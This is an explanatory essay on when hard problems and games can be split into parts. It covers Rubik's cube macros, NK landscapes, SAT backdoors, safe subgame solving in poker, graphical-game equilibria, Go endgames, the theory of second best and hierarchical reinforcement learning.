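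The cube does split if the player uses different moves. Korf searched for macros, which are fixed sequences of turns that each put one more piece in place. A macro may disturb finished pieces along the way, but it puts them back by the end. A player with a full table of macros can therefore complete the pieces one at a time. With ten subgoals and 20 macros for each, a table of 200 macros would cover about ten trillion arrangements. Finding all the macros takes about as long as solving one scrambled cube without them, so the table saves time from the second cube onwards.

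Macro solutions are longer than necessary, at worst by a factor equal to the number of subgoals. Korf, in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, later found the shortest solutions to randomly scrambled full-size cubes, and their median length appears to be 18 moves. That program used solutions to parts of the cube to guide a search over the whole problem, not as pieces of the answer. It stored the exact number of moves needed to solve certain subsets of the pieces. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving any subset, so the program could abandon a line of search as soon as the stored number exceeded the moves it had left.

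A later experiment with learned subgoals shows how much this wider search can matter. In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021), a neural network proposed intermediate arrangements of the cube. A program that searched among these proposals, and could drop one line and return to another, solved 99.9% of cubes. A simpler program, which used the same network to generate complete sequences of subgoals independently and then picked the best sequence, solved none of 1,000 cubes.

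Even a serialisable problem may be hard. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The subgoals have a clear order, since the largest disc can go to its final place first and stay there. But 10 discs take 1,023 moves and 20 take more than a million. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) proves that some other problems with serialisable subgoals need exponentially long solutions, and that finding the right order is often difficult.

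The same paper cites a result by Tom Bylander about a property that guarantees macros like Korf's. A problem has this property if its features can be ordered so that each move's effect on a feature depends only on that feature and the ones before it. Checking for the property is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it even harder than the travelling salesman problem. So there is probably no quick, general way to find out whether a problem has a convenient division.

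Many practical problems are easier than this. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner found that many standard test problems for planning programs are provably easy when there is only one goal. The difficulty comes from having several goals at once, and a simple search helped both to order the goals and to achieve them.

### Many choices at once

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised a model, called the NK model, for studying what happens as interactions become more common. It works as follows:

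1. There are N yes-or-no choices, so a plan is a string of N zeros and ones.
2. Each choice makes a contribution that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other choices.
3. A computer draws the contributions at random between 0 and 1, with a separate draw for each combination of those K + 1 settings.
4. The payoff of a plan is the average of its N contributions.

Frenken, Marengo and Valente, in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*, give two examples with three choices.

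| Plan | K = 0 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 011 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

With K = 0, the choices don't interact. Someone who changes one choice at a time and keeps every improvement reaches the best plan, 110, from any starting point. With K = 2, every choice interacts with every other, and there are two peaks, meaning plans that no single change can improve. The best plan is 100, but the same search always ends at 010 if it starts from 001, 010 or 011. Changing the first two choices together would lead from 010 to 100. Whether a searcher gets stuck at a plan therefore depends partly on how many choices they can change at once.

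The number of peaks grows quickly with K. When every choice affects every other, each plan's payoff is an independent random number. With 12 choices, a plan has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one choice, so it has a 1 in 13 chance of beating them all. The 4,096 possible plans therefore include about 315 peaks on average. A searcher who stops at the first peak will probably miss the best one.

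Changing one thing at a time works much better when K is small but not zero. It may not find the best plan, but it often finds a good one. In Kauffman's simulations, the peaks then tended to be high and to resemble each other, and searchers reached the higher ones from more starting points.

Frenken and colleagues asked how small blocks of choices can be if solving each block separately must still find the best plan. A block can be solved separately if giving its choices their best settings never lowers the payoff, whatever the other choices are. Together, the blocks must cover every choice. The largest block determines how hard the search is, because k yes-or-no choices have 2ᵏ combinations.

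The blocks needed to find the exact optimum grew sharply as soon as K rose above zero. In one set of 100 random landscapes, the largest block contained 11.89 choices on average, almost as many as if every choice had affected every other. Even a few direct interactions can link all the choices, because each choice affects others, which affect others in turn.

Some problems are easier to solve if the choices are made in the right order. Suppose there are five choices. The first has a setting that is best whatever the others are, and each later choice has a clear best setting once the earlier ones are settled. Dividing this problem into separate blocks would leave all five choices in one block, but they can still be settled one at a time in order.

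Accepting a slightly worse plan helps more, because the problem then splits into smaller blocks. Frenken and colleagues let the result fall short of the best by a chosen percentage, and the blocks shrank sharply as that percentage rose. Each choice removed from the largest block halves the time needed to search it.

They also had 180 simulated searchers compete on problems with 12 choices. Each searcher divided the problem into equal blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 choices and changed one block at a time at random. On a problem that really consisted of three blocks of four, all the searchers with blocks of four found the best plan quickly. Those with blocks of 1, 2 or 3 got stuck, and so did some with blocks of six, because the boundary between their two blocks cut one of the real blocks in half. Searchers that treated all 12 choices as a single block improved steadily but very slowly.

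In another round, the program regularly replaced the 30 worst searchers with copies of better ones. Searchers using the correct division usually took over, except when the problem had to be kept as a single block. In that case, searchers with small blocks reached decent plans so quickly that their copies replaced the searchers that would eventually have found the best plan.

The same happened on a nearly decomposable problem, with strong links inside each group of four choices and a single link from each group to the next. Searchers with blocks of four beat those that considered all the choices together, even though only those considering everything were guaranteed to find the best plan eventually.

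This somewhat supports the view that a much stronger optimiser gains little. If a rough division comes within a few per cent of the best plan, a full search can add only those few per cent. But the searchers that considered all 12 choices guessed at random, and a strong optimiser would search more intelligently. NK payoffs are also random, whereas the interactions in a real problem may follow a pattern that makes the problem much easier.

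### Small hard cores in real problems

Good evidence about real problems comes from programs that solve satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "A is true or B is false", and the task is to satisfy them all at once. Engineers use SAT to check chip designs and plan deliveries. SAT is NP-hard, yet modern programs routinely solve industrial problems with many thousands of variables.

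One explanation is that some variables matter far more than others. If a rule requires that A be true or B be false, then making A false settles B, which may settle several other variables. A backdoor is a set of variables that, given the right values, allows a fast and simple procedure to work out the rest. Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, found a backdoor of only 12 variables in a delivery-planning problem with 6,783. Twelve variables have 4,096 combinations, which a computer can try almost instantly, while the number of combinations for the full problem is more than 2,000 digits long.

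A small backdoor only helps someone who can find it. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, far too many to try blindly, so SAT programs use rules of thumb to pick promising variables. The hard part of such a problem can be tiny and still determine almost everything else, so one can't leave it unsolved and work on the other 6,771 variables.

Another explanation is that the variables in industrial problems form clusters. To measure this, researchers link two variables whenever they appear in the same condition, then compare how many links fall inside clusters with how many would by chance. *The Community Structure of SAT Formulas* (Ansótegui, Giráldez-Cru and Levy, 2012) found strong clustering in most industrial problems but not in random ones.

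Clusters do not guarantee that a problem is easy, though. Placing a thousand trivial, unconnected problems beside one very hard problem would make the network look highly modular, but the hard problem would be as hard as before. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves that strongly clustered problems remain NP-hard in general. It also studies random problems designed to have clusters like industrial ones, and shows that for some highly clustered kinds, the standard type of SAT program would almost always need exponentially long proofs to settle them.

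An organisation chart or a diagram of who talks to whom is therefore weak evidence about how hard a firm's decisions are. A few links between departments may impose the most important constraints, and a single department may have a problem that nobody can solve.

### Which part to tackle first

If the hard parts determine much of the rest, solving the easy parts first often wastes work. Suppose a firm is designing a drill and has five possible motors, only one of which will pass a safety test. Each test takes a day, and designing the casing, grip and packaging for a motor takes ten days. If the firm tests the motors first, it needs about 13 days on average, three for tests and ten for the design. If it completes the design for each motor before testing it, it needs about 33 days and throws most of the designs away.

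Putting an object into orbit is a more dramatic case. A balloon can carry it most of the way to space, and a tall enough tower could carry it the whole way, but it would fall back down. To stay in orbit, it has to travel sideways at nearly eight kilometres a second. Gaining height is the easy part, and a design that starts with the best way to do that may contribute almost nothing to the final solution.

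People make everyday planning decisions in the right order without much thought. Someone visiting their parents for Christmas books the flight weeks ahead and leaves planning the trip to the airport until the last few days, because there are many ways to get to an airport and few seats on the plane. This works because most constraints involve only a few of the choices. For example, the departure time affects when to leave home but not which toothbrush to pack.

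Starting with an easy part makes more sense when nobody yet knows which parts are hard. In that case, a quick attempt at a whole solution can be useful even if it is bound to fail. If several rough designs for reaching orbit all fail for lack of sideways speed, the designer has found the constraint to work on next.

An unpredictable part cannot be solved first, but the planner can still check whether it affects the other choices by working out the best plan for each extreme of what might happen. If a choice is the same in every plan, the planner can make it without waiting to see what happens. The firm that buys and resells cordless drills can probably choose the colour of the casing without knowing what its rival will do, but it cannot set the price that way, because the best price depends on whether the rival launches a new drill.

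## Theory: when a game between several players splits

The firm that resells cordless drills must consider its rival when it sets its price, but it can still divide the problem if the two firms act in turn and see each other's moves. Suppose it publishes a price for the year, and the rival then launches its own drill only if that price is above $110. For each possible price, the firm can work out what the rival will do and what its own profit will be. At $110 or less, the rival doesn't launch, and the firm makes the most profit, $450,000, by charging $110. Above $110, the rival launches, and the firm makes at most $160,000. So the firm should charge $110 rather than the $130 that would be best without a rival.

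This method is backward induction. It starts with the last decisions in a game, finds the best move at each, and replaces each position with the payoff that move leads to. The decisions before those then become the last ones, and the process repeats until it reaches the start. The interface between a later position and the earlier game is a single number when one player's gain is always the other's loss, and one number per player in other games.

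Backward induction works because everyone can see the position. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) points out that the best move then depends only on the current position and what can follow it, not on how the players got there or what they would have done in other parts of the game. *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker* (Ha, 2016) gives the example of chess endings with up to seven pieces, for which researchers have computed perfect play in advance.

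The split saves a lot of memory. In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) calculate that cutting a game at its halfway point leaves pieces whose size is about the square root of the whole game's. A game with a trillion positions becomes roughly a million subgames of a million positions each, and a computer has to hold only one at a time. Researchers solved checkers, which has 5 × 10²⁰ positions, by dividing it this way. A simple form of two-player poker has less than 1/500 as many positions, but it was still unsolved when Burch and colleagues wrote because the usual methods had to store the whole strategy at once.

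Saving memory is not always enough. Chess splits just as cleanly as checkers but remains intractable.

### A coin that only one player sees

Poker is hard to split this way because its players hide their cards. Brown and Sandholm show the difficulty with a much smaller game. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 can either sell the coin or play on. Selling ends the game and pays Player 1 $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails. If Player 1 plays on, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and gains $1 if it is wrong. Player 2 loses whatever Player 1 gains, and vice versa.

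Suppose Player 2 guesses heads with probability q. Playing on is then worth 1 − 2q to Player 1 if the coin is heads, and 2q − 1 if it is tails. Player 1 takes the better option in each case, and so receives on average

½ × max(0.5, 1 − 2q) + ½ × max(−0.5, 2q − 1).

This equals the distance between q and ¼. If Player 2 always guesses heads, Player 1 sells heads, plays on with tails and averages $0.75. If Player 2 always guesses tails, Player 1 averages $0.25. If Player 2 guesses heads a quarter of the time, Player 1 averages zero. Player 2 can't do better, because Player 1 can always average zero by selling every coin.

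If tails instead sells for $0.50 and heads for −$0.50, the same calculation gives the distance between q and ¾, so Player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time. Player 2 could lose $0.50 a game by still guessing heads only a quarter of the time.

The payoffs for right and wrong guesses are the same in both versions, and a sale ends the game before Player 2 has anything to decide. The sale still matters because it affects which coins Player 1 is tempted to play on with. When heads sells well, Player 1 is tempted to sell heads and play on with tails, so Player 2 has to guess tails most of the time. Buyers of used cars have a similar problem, since the cars on offer depend on what their owners could get by keeping them.

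Knowing the odds is not enough either. If Player 1 plays on equally often with heads and tails, the odds are even and every guess does equally well, but only one mixture of guesses leaves Player 1 with nothing to gain by changing strategy. Burch and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Always choosing rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but it loses every time once the opponent switches to paper.

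### Safe subgame solving

A game with hidden information can still be split if more information passes between the parts. Poker programs usually start with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, which they compute from a simplified version of the game. When play reaches a subgame, they try to improve that part of the blueprint.

In Brown and Sandholm's example, Player 2 can also forfeit instead of guessing, which pays Player 1 $1 and is never a good idea. The blueprint has Player 2 guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and forfeit the rest of the time. An opponent who knew this could make $0.50 a game.

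The blueprint also predicts that Player 1 will play on with three quarters of heads and half of tails. If so, 60% of the coins that reach Player 2 are heads, and the best reply is to guess heads every time. But an opponent who anticipated this would sell heads, play on with tails and make an average of $0.75 a game. Solving the subgame as if the prediction were correct therefore leaves Player 2 worse off against this opponent than following the rough blueprint would. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving, although it did surprisingly well in most of their poker experiments.

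Burch and colleagues found a safe method. For each thing the opponent might privately know, it records how much the opponent could get from the subgame against the blueprint. In the coin game, playing on is worth $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. The program then solves a modified subgame in which Player 1 may take these amounts instead of facing the guess. If Player 2 never forfeits, keeping Player 1 within both limits requires

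1 − 2q ≤ 0 and 2q − 1 ≤ 0.5,

so Player 2 must guess heads between half and three quarters of the time. Player 1 can then make between $0.25 and $0.50 a game, which is never more than against the blueprint.

Burch and colleagues prove that this holds in general for two players with opposed interests. If the opponent can get no more than before, whatever it privately knows, the new strategy for the whole game is no easier to exploit than the old one. This doesn't guarantee improvement, because keeping the blueprint also satisfies the limits. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses a stricter kind of equilibrium to choose better strategies from those that qualify.

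These limits still don't give the right answer of a quarter, because they leave out the sale. Player 1 gives up $0.50 by playing on with heads, so Player 2 can safely let Player 1 earn up to $0.50 with heads in the subgame. Brown and Sandholm's method adds the amounts given up in this way to the limits, which here allows Player 2 to guess heads as rarely as a quarter of the time.

The correct limits would be $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails, which are what Player 1 gets from each coin when Player 2 guesses as well as possible. Only q = ¼ satisfies both limits. If the two numbers were swapped, q would be ¾. Player 2 can therefore solve the subgame alone after all, provided these two numbers are right.

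Good estimates work almost as well. Brown and Sandholm prove that, if all moves are public and no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ easier to exploit than if the program had solved all the subgames together. Estimating these values can be much easier than finding good strategies. In a simplified form of poker, a model 0.02% of the size of the game produced strategies with serious weaknesses, but its estimate of the game's value was 35 units, compared with a true value of about 37.

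In Texas hold'em, where each player has two hidden cards, the interface needs at most 1,326 numbers, one for each hand the opponent might hold, plus the odds that each of the program's own hands would have reached this point. That is more than the single number needed in chess, but far fewer than the 10¹⁶¹ decision points in the no-limit game. The method was a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, and *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) still builds on it.

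Solving subgames separately can also use the same allowance twice. Suppose that after Player 1 plays on, a public coin toss sends both players to one of two identical guessing games, and that under the blueprint Player 2 guesses heads half the time in each. Player 1 can then average $0.25. Player 2 can reduce this to zero by always guessing tails in one game. But if Player 2 solves the other game separately and also switches to always guessing tails there, Player 1 can average $0.25 again. Each change was right as long as the other game stayed as it was. Brown and Sandholm therefore divide the allowance between subgames.

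### Players who affect only their neighbours

Games can also split between players. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2013; first presented in 2001) introduced graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of a few neighbours in a network. Its examples include salespeople who compete only with those in adjacent regions, and employees who deal mainly with their immediate supervisors.

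Suppose 30 shops stand in a row, each chooses a high or a low price, and each loses customers only to the shops next door. A complete table of payoffs would need about 32 billion numbers, one for each shop under each combination of prices. If the table for each shop covers only the prices of that shop and its neighbours, 240 numbers are enough.

Even when the game has a short description, the shops can still affect one another. If one cuts its price, its neighbours may respond, then their neighbours, and so on to the end of the street.

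Kearns and colleagues found a way to solve such games when the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops. First, each player at the tip of a branch works out which of its own strategies could be part of an equilibrium for each strategy its neighbour might use, and passes the neighbour a table of the answers. The neighbour combines the tables from all its branches into a new one and passes that on. When the tables reach the player at the root, that player picks a strategy that fits them and sends instructions back along the branches. If players can only choose probabilities in steps of 1%, each table has 101 × 101, or about 10,000, yes-or-no entries.

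Rounding the probabilities makes the result approximate. In an approximate equilibrium with error ε, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Finding an exact equilibrium can be far harder. In the table below, "fast" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game.

| Network | Exact equilibrium | Approximate equilibrium |
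|---|---|---|
| Path or single loop, two actions each | Fast | Fast |
| Tree, two actions each | No fast method known | Fast |
| Tree with 20 actions each, or path with 400 | PPAD-hard | Fast for any chosen error |
| General network, two actions each | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard for every fixed error below ½ |

John Nash proved that every one of these games has at least one equilibrium, but that doesn't make one easy to find. PPAD is a family of problems that always have a solution, where the difficulty is finding it. A fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would give fast methods for the whole family, and computer scientists think no such method exists.

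In *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020) proved the hardness results for trees and paths. These hold even when each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games with its neighbours. According to the paper, Littman, Kearns and Singh published a fast exact method for trees with two actions per player, but other researchers later found that it did not work.

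This hardness may seem surprising, since a tree looks as easy to cut as any network. In the proof, the exact probabilities with which players randomise carry the intermediate results of a long calculation from one player to the next. These probabilities must be extremely precise, even though they pass across only a single link. For approximate equilibria, *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) gives a fast method for trees in which the number of actions per player stays below a fixed limit.

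An approximate equilibrium isn't always good enough. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, point out that some players may change strategy to avoid even very small losses, and that with many players it is hard to choose a margin of error that everyone will accept. In business and politics, though, people seldom know their payoffs to within 1%, so results about approximate equilibria are usually more relevant.

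When the network of players contains loops, even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to find. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games*, proved that in general networks with two actions per player, finding an equilibrium with any fixed error below ½ is PPAD-hard. An error of ½ is easy to reach, because if every player tosses a fair coin, each takes the better action half the time and can gain at most ½ by switching. So in the worst case, no known fast method does reliably better than tossing coins.

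The results are more encouraging when payoffs are sums of two-player games. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a fast method with an error of 0.191 when each player has two actions, and cites an earlier proof that getting the error below about 0.088 is PPAD-hard. It is still unknown whether a fast method can achieve an error between those figures.

Networks with a few loops fall in between. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (2026) considers equilibria in which nobody randomises, and measures how far a network is from being a tree by its treewidth w, which is 1 for a tree. If each player has a actions and depends on at most Δ others, finding such an equilibrium, or showing that none exists, takes time at most a^((Δ+1)w) times a fixed power of the game's size. With two actions and three neighbours, the first factor is 16 for a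 tree and about a trillion when w = 10.

The PCP for PPAD conjecture implies that ignoring a few players who are hard to satisfy does not, in general, avoid the difficulty. If it holds, finding strategies that nearly satisfy all but a small fixed fraction of the players is PPAD-hard, even when each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture in 2026.

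Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a still stronger result for games in which everyone may affect everyone else, in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. Under an assumption about how hard PPAD problems are, for any fixed error below 1 and any fixed fraction of dissatisfied players below 1, there is some number of players at which no fast method works. In October 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked disproof of a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, based on a faster algorithm for SAT, according to the Czech technology site Root.cz in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Deng and colleagues explain that such algorithms don't directly contradict the assumption they use.

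The problem can become easier if the players have a trusted device that gives each of them private advice. If nobody can gain by ignoring the advice, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Ha's example is a traffic light, which means two drivers at a crossroads don't have to predict each other. Elkind and colleagues note that there are fast ways to find a correlated equilibrium when each player has few neighbours. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is still NP-hard.

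Many games also have several equilibria, which causes problems even when all of them are easy to find. If half the shops on a street prepare for a high-price equilibrium and the other half for a low-price one, each half may have solved its own part correctly, but the two solutions will be incompatible. The tree method prevents this by sending instructions from the root, but real competitors rarely have anyone who can send such instructions.

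### Separate regions that share one turn

A game may be hard to play as a whole even when its parts don't affect each other. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. Müller and Gasser (1996) observe in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* that the board usually breaks up into separate regions towards the end. Stones that the opponent cannot capture wall the regions off, so a move in one changes nothing in the others. Mathematicians call such a combination a sum of games, and on each turn a player moves in just one of them.

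Suppose it is Black's turn and two regions are left. In the quiet region, whoever moves first gains a fixed number of points. In the other region, Black can gain 1 point and threaten to gain 10 more with a second move there. White can stop the threat by replying, or remove the whole opportunity by moving there first. The table gives Black's final lead if both play as well as possible after Black's first move.

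| Black's first move | Quiet region worth 3 | Quiet region worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Region with the threat | 4 | 3 |
| Quiet region | 3 | 8 |

When the quiet region is worth 3, Black should make the threat. White has to answer, and Black then takes the quiet region as well. When the quiet region is worth 8, White ignores the threat and takes the quiet region instead. Black's best move therefore depends on both regions, even though the stones in one don't affect those in the other.

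Players can check every order of play when there are two regions, but with fifty there are far too many orders to check. Morris (1981) proved in *Playing disjunctive sums is polynomial space complete* that playing such sums perfectly is PSPACE-hard in general, even when each game in the sum is small. Wolfe (2002) showed in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that the same is true of Go positions whose regions are completely walled off and have small game trees.

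The hard part is choosing which region to move in next, because a player can move in only one per turn. A company that competes with a rival in ten unrelated markets but can afford only one campaign at a time has a similar problem. Ten excellent local managers would not solve it, because none of them decides which market comes first.

This is a worst-case result, so ordinary positions may be much easier. If each region offered only a fixed gain to whoever moved there first, both players could simply take the largest remaining gain on each turn. By 1996, Müller and Gasser's program Explorer could play a substantial class of endgames perfectly.

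### When nobody knows the whole game

All these theorems assume a complete list of the players, their possible moves and the payoffs, which nobody has for a price war or an election. Even if every price is public, the rival knows its own costs and the drill firm doesn't, so the firm could only guess at the $110 threshold. Uncertainty about payoffs is a kind of hidden information, so most real contests are more like the coin game than like chess, even when all the moves are public.

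Small mistakes about payoffs may matter little. If Player 2 in the coin game misjudges both sale values by $0.10, the error costs at most $0.05 a game. Overlooking a possible move can be much worse. If Player 2 didn't know that coins could be sold, they would expect heads and tails equally often and think every guess equally good. They might then always guess heads, which could lose them up to $0.75 a game.

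Programs can handle some surprises as they happen. If an opponent in an auction bids $101 and the program has planned only for bids of $100, Brown and Sandholm's method adds the new bid to the model and solves the subgame again. This works because the program can observe the bid and already has the rules. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Daphne Koller doubted that such methods would work in a world full of "unknown unknowns".

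The safety guarantee also depends on having two players with opposed interests. An opponent's mistakes can then only help, and Michael Bowling, one of the inventors of the safe method, told the same magazine that there is no need to care about them. With a third player, or when the players share some interests, one player's mistake can hurt another who has done nothing wrong. Bowling said it then becomes important to understand what the others want, which may be more than money.

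The hardness results also apply to a player's opponents. If no fast method can find an equilibrium, there is little reason to assume that rival firms or parties have found one. A stronger optimiser might therefore gain more by learning how its actual opponents behave than by computing how ideal opponents would behave. Tuomas Sandholm acknowledged that poker programs that don't try to exploit their opponents may win less than they could, especially against weak players.

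## Theory: what improving one part is worth

The value of improving a part depends on how the parts combine. In the earlier example, people scored 98 out of a possible 100 on an easy part, 50 out of 52 on an unpredictable one and 40 out of 90 on a middling one. We can treat these scores as chances of success and compare three ways of combining them. The parts may add up, with each success worth the same on its own. They may multiply, because the plan needs all three to succeed and they succeed independently. Or the weakest part may set the result, as when a factory can work no faster than its slowest stage.

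| What improves | Parts add up | All must succeed | Weakest part decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.88 | 0.196 | 0.40 |
| Easy part, to 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| Unpredictable part, to 0.52 | 1.90 | 0.204 | 0.40 |
| Middling part, to 0.90 | 2.38 | 0.441 | 0.50 |
| All three | 2.42 | 0.468 | 0.52 |

Perfect play improves the result by 29% if the result is the sum of the three parts and by 30% if the weakest part decides it, but more than doubles it if all three parts must succeed. Perfecting only the easy part adds about 1% when the parts are summed, 2% when all must succeed, and nothing when the weakest part decides the result.

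Small improvements to easy parts can also produce a large overall gain, because the success rates of the parts multiply. If people complete each step of a 20-step plan 98% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only 67% of the time. An optimiser that never failed at any step would raise that to 100%, though it improved each step by only two percentage points. Gwern calls this a "leaky pipeline", and suggests that scientific output may depend on motivation, intelligence, creativity and other factors multiplied together. Someone 10% better in motivation, intelligence and creativity would then produce 33% more.

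Other ways of combining the parts support the sceptics' view. If one step of a 20-step plan succeeds 5% of the time whatever anyone does, perfecting the other 19 can't raise the plan's chances above 5%. If success on any one of the three parts in the table were enough, people would already succeed 99.4% of the time.

Sometimes the parts' scores cannot be meaningfully added up. A cheap supply contract is worth only the extra profit it brings, so a firm that credits its negotiators with the saving and its sales team with the resulting profit counts the same money twice. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* makes the same point about anything people value only for what it leads to.

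### Small advantages over many rounds

A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 independent rounds. The chance is only 59% over five rounds, and it takes about 270 rounds to reach 95%. A player with a larger advantage needs far fewer rounds. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, as rated in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Based on those ratings, Komodo would win about 94% of games and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

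Gains can compound even when there is no contest to win. For example, an investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has 32% more money after 30 years.

The 84% depends on the rounds being independent. If a single recession decides most of them, the player's chance of winning the majority stays close to 55%. Many strategic decisions are also rare. A firm may set prices every week but choose a new line of business only once in ten years, and by then its rivals may have copied whatever gave it the advantage.

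### When improving a part does harm

At the firm that resells cordless drills, negotiators whose bonus depended on unit cost bought more drills than the firm could profitably sell. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wrote about this kind of mistake in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), an early paper in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military and business operations. He complained that analysts usually adopted the first plausible measure of success that came to mind. He thought that calculating the best solution by the wrong measure answered the wrong question, and could leave the client worse off than having no analysis.

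Sub-optimisation means finding the best decision for one part as a step towards a larger objective. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Suboptimization* gives the example of improving a city's streetcars when the real aim is better public transport, and notes that analysts can't avoid sub-optimising because nobody can consider everything at once. Suppose the city removes half its streetcar stops. This saves 6,000 passengers four minutes a day each, but 4,000 others lose ten minutes a day each because they have to walk further. The streetcars are faster, but passengers overall lose 16,000 minutes a day.

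Streetcar speed would be a safe target if, with bus and train service unchanged, every change that raised it also improved public transport overall. Even then, improving each service separately might not produce the best system, just as the drill maker could not get to its new battery and new plant by changing one thing at a time.

Economics was the only discipline Hitch knew of that had tried to work out how lower-level and higher-level choices fit together, according to a passage quoted in *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*.

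### The second best

By 1956, economists knew that, under strict conditions, an economy does best when every price equals the cost of producing one more unit. That year, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* that when one price is stuck too high, setting all the others equal to that cost is usually not the best the government can do.

Lancaster gives the example of an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change and a monopoly that the government regulates (quoted in Gradoz, 2025, *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*). In this economy, the regulated monopoly should generally charge more than cost.

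Suppose a unit of electricity or gas costs $60 to supply, and a town buys 80 units of each when both sell at $60. Every $3 added to the price of one cuts its sales by four units and raises sales of the other by two. The table shows the combined benefit to buyers and sellers.

| Electricity price | Gas price | Combined benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $9,600 |
| $100 | $60 | $8,533 |
| $100 | $80 | $8,800 |
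| $100 | $100 | $8,533 |

If the price of electricity is fixed at $100, gas at $60 attracts people who would be better served by electricity, which costs no more to supply. Raising the price of gas to $80 moves some of them back to electricity. If the price of one had no effect on sales of the other, the best price for gas would still be $60.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) shows that the theorem applies beyond economics to any problem in which the choices vary continuously, small changes have small effects, and there is a limit on how much of everything one can have at once. The best solution to such a problem satisfies a set of conditions on the rates at which to trade one thing for another. If something prevents one of these conditions from holding, satisfying the others is in general no longer best.

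The main exception is separability, which means roughly that the right trade-off between two things doesn't depend on how much there is of anything else. Later economists showed that the remaining conditions still hold if both the objective and the limits are separable in the required way. Wiens cites economists who think such separability would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products.

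People often stretch the theorem too far. As Wiens explains, it applies when an obstacle breaks one of the trade-off conditions, not whenever a plan falls short of the ideal. (Wiens's own numerical example, about freedom, equality and security, is a poor illustration. Its two conditions reduce to the same equation, so breaking one breaks the other automatically.)

Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that if the total value is the sum of the values of separate goods, it still makes sense to raise each value as far as the limits allow. But this doesn't always mean getting as close to the ideal as possible. For example, a town that can afford only five-sevenths of a bridge should build none of it.

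Because of the theorem, an optimiser has to know more. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* observes that if each market could be corrected separately, a policymaker would need to know only that market's current state and its ideal condition. In fact, the policymaker also needs to know how the market affects others. The gas regulator, for example, can easily find the $80 price, but only by studying other markets as well as gas.

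### The nearest door

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the same problem when they divided tasks for AI systems. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two standards for a policy made of subtasks:

- A **recursively optimal** policy does each subtask as well as possible, given how it does the smaller subtasks inside it.
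- A **hierarchically optimal** policy gets the best overall result that the chosen division into subtasks allows.

Dietterich's example is a robot that has to leave a room and reach a goal in the next one. The robot loses one point for each move. The room has two doors, and the goal is two moves from the upper door but six from the lower one. If the robot starts four moves from the upper door and two from the lower, the best way to do the subtask "leave the room" is to use the lower door. The whole trip then takes eight moves, whereas using the upper door would take six.

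The fix is to deduct 2 points when the robot finishes at the upper door and 6 when it finishes at the lower one. The robot then loses 4 + 2 = 6 points by leaving through the upper door and 2 + 6 = 8 by leaving through the lower, so the best way to do the subtask is also the best for the whole trip. But the designer has to know these deductions in advance, and they depend on what happens in the next room. Dietterich describes an earlier method that starts with guesses and keeps correcting them. It eventually finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the whole problem without dividing it.

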